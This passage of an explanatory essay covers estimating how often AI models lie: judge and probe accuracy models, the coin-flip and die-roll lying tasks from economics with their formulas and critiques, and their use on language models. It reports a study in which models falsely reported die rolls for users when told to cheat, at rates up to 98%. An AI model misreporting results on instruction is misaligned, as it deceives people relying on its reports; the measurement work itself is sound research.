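Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments. The intervals for prevalence contained the true value about 90% of the time, but on the balanced data the intervals for the false positive rate became about twelve times as wide. The estimated share of correct answers was off by an average of 34 percentage points when J was below 0.2 and by 2.7 points when J was above 0.8, and even an error of 2.7 points is too large for estimating a lie rate of 1%.

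For the weakest judges, with J about 0.16, revealing the true labels of just five to seven answers cut the average error from 29 points to 3. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled answers with nearly the same mix of right and wrong as the whole sample.

With three or more detectors, researchers can also model shared errors, but they have to assume how those errors are related. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) describes this approach. Ignoring shared errors can make the best detector look like the worst. For example, if two judges read only the text and miss the same subtle lies, a probe that catches those lies will disagree with both, and a model that assumes independent errors will tend to count the probe's correct flags as false alarms.

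### Coins and dice

Economists who study lying have avoided the problem of unknown error rates by using tasks where they know how often honest people would give each answer. In one such task, a participant flips a coin in private, reports the result, and earns money for reporting heads. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but honest people should report heads about half the time.

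Suppose 70 of 100 people report heads. About 50 of them really saw heads, so 20 of the 50 who saw tails must have lied, which is 40%. In general, if a share r report the paying result and its probability is q, the estimated share of liars is

(r − q) / (1 − q)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Treat a report of heads as a flag, and a liar as someone who would report heads whatever the coin showed. The flag catches every liar, so Se = 1. An honest person reports heads with probability q, so the false positive rate is q and Sp = 1 − q. Putting these into the formula gives

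(r + (1 − q) − 1) / (1 + (1 − q) − 1) = (r − q) / (1 − q)

For a coin, J is 0.5. Researchers don't need a validation set, because a fair coin has the same false positive rate everywhere. They have to assume that nobody lies downward, by reporting tails after seeing heads. That assumption seems safe for people. In one experiment with a die that secretly transmitted its result, only nine of 2,880 reports were lower than the real roll.

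The formula also assumes that exactly half of the participants saw heads. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, tried to allow for luck. If R of N people report heads and T of them really saw heads, then a fraction (R − T)/(N − T) of those who saw tails lied. They calculated this fraction for every possible T from 0 to R, weighted each result by the probability that a fair coin would give T heads, and averaged. If 60 of 100 people report heads, the method estimates that 19.6% of those who saw tails lied, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 33.7%. The simple formula gives a similar estimate of 20%.

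Hugh-Jones (2019) found in a published reply, *True lies*, that these intervals are much too narrow. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true probability of lying only 71% of the time. If ten out of ten people report heads, the method estimates that 100% are liars, with an interval from 100% to 100%, although some of the ten may be honest people who saw heads. One mistake is that the weights ignore the reports, even though many reports of heads are also evidence that many coins landed heads. The other is that the method estimates what share of the people who happened to see tails lied, whereas researchers usually want to know how likely people are to lie.

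For samples of at least 100, Hugh-Jones recommends an ordinary binomial interval, converted to a lying rate with the simple formula. For smaller samples, he recommends a Bayesian interval. Both intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. If 60 out of 100 people report heads, the binomial interval runs from 0% to 39%, so the reports are not clear evidence that anyone lied. Many experiments are too small, according to both papers. With 100 people, 10% of whom are liars, Hugh-Jones's Bayesian method would detect lying only about 21% of the time.

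Measuring rare lies would require far larger samples. To estimate a lying rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, researchers would need about 154,000 coin flips. If they used a die and paid only for a six, they would need about 32,000 rolls, because fewer honest reports would look like lies.

### Dice games for language models

We can't rely on a language model to flip its own coin. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that Llama 3 answered "heads" in all 660 flips at ordinary randomness settings. Nothing suggests that it was lying, but it has no fair coin, so the honest distribution is unknown and an outside program has to supply the result of each flip.

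*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the die task in which models reported rolls on behalf of people who earned more for higher numbers. When instructed to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they were paid to comply. The models are old, and because their lies were prompted, these rates measure willingness to follow dishonest instructions rather than how often a model lies unprompted.

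Researchers could remove the instruction and leave only the incentive. They wouldn't need the coin-flip formula, because they can record every roll the model sees. If a model reads "3" and reports "6", anyone can check that it lied. About 1,500 losing rolls would be enough to estimate a 1% lying rate to within half a percentage point. But this would measure the lying rate only in dice games, and ordinary conversations rarely contain anything as easy to check.
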